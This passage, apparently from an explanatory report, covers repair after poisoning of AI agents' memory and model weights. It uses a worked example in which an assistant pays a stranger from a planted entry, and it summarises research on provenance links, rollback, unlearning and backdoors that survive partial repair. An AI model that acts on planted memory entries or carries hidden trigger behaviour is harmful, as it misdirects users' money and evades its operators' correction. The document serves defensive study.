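The owner deletes A. When the next invoice arrives, the assistant finds C and D and pays the stranger again.

To repair the damage completely, the software follows the links from A to C and from C to D, and withdraws A, C and D before the assistant can use them. It can then rebuild the summary from B alone, so the summary gives only the delivery day. The payment steps have to wait until someone confirms the correct number. If the software never recorded that C came from A, it will find neither C nor D.

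*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that in six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 89.6% of the affected entries remained usable after a source was deleted. These were ordinary deletions, not attacks, but the same copying would preserve a planted lie. The paper's own system, MemoRepair, left none usable when its record of links was complete, but it then rebuilt only 22.4% of the candidate entries on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. The rest stayed withdrawn, along with any useful information in them.

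Small gaps in the record had large effects. With 1% of the links missing, 17.7% of affected entries remained usable, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. This happens because one missing link hides everything derived through it. If an entry depends on a chain of k links and each link is missing with probability p, the repair fails to reach it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With k = 19, this gives about 17% and 62%, close to the measured results, although the real links need not form simple chains.

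Operators need provenance, a record of where stored information came from, to repair damage as well as to prevent it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a fact may survive in logs, summaries, search indexes and learned skills, and that a summary which omits its sources removes the information needed to find those copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that operators report which copies they repaired and tested, and which they could not reach.

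Repairing memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that withdraws a false entry, isolates the summaries made from it, reverses later actions where possible, and records the rest as irreversible. Friday's payment to the stranger might be irreversible, in which case only the bank could help.

Operators can also restore an earlier copy of the whole memory without needing any links. Sunday's copy contains none of the false entries, but restoring it also erases the true delivery day and everything else the assistant learned during the week. Tuesday's copy would bring the false number back. The operator therefore has to know when the attack happened, which may be difficult if its first effect appeared months later.

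*memorywire* (2026) tested recovery on a memory store with 30 poisoned entries of five kinds. Methods scored higher for removing the poison, keeping useful memories and preventing the poison from returning. Doing nothing or deleting everything scored zero. Detectors that examined content scored only 0.036, while provenance and rollback were effective. But no automatic method that preserved the useful memories could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise true entry from a trusted source. The paper's recovery tool isolates such entries for a person to review.

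### When the lesson is in the weights

If a model learned the harmful behavior in training, the most dependable repair is to go back to a copy from before it saw the poisoned data and retrain it without that data. OpenAI had a simpler case when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, because it knew which update had caused the problem. With a hidden backdoor, the developer first has to discover that something is wrong and then find the examples responsible. If the poisoned data was used in pretraining, the only clean copy may be one from early in that expensive process.

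Unlearning is an alternative to retraining that takes less computing. The developer trains the existing model further to suppress what it learned from chosen examples while keeping its other abilities. Zhao and colleagues compared retraining with seven unlearning methods on an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. Retraining suppressed 91.8% of the unwanted material, while LUNE, the unlearning method that took the least computing, suppressed 86.4%. The retrained version passed the researchers' checks in 92.5% of cases, compared with 84.9% for LUNE, but retraining took 8.4 times as much computing.

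An agent may need repairs to both its weights and its memory. When only the weights were repaired, using LUNE, the agent still relied on withdrawn information in 83.4% of its actions because copies remained in its memory. When only the memory was repaired, suppression within the adapter was 12.5%. Repairing both removed the stored copies and raised suppression to 86.4%.

Zhao and colleagues warn that these results are not exact erasure. The developer also has to specify what an unlearning method should remove. If the attack's trigger is unknown, the developer might suppress only the examples it has found, leaving the backdoor working for wordings it never tested. A clean model can also relearn the lie if the developer later trains it on chats or saved memories that still contain it.
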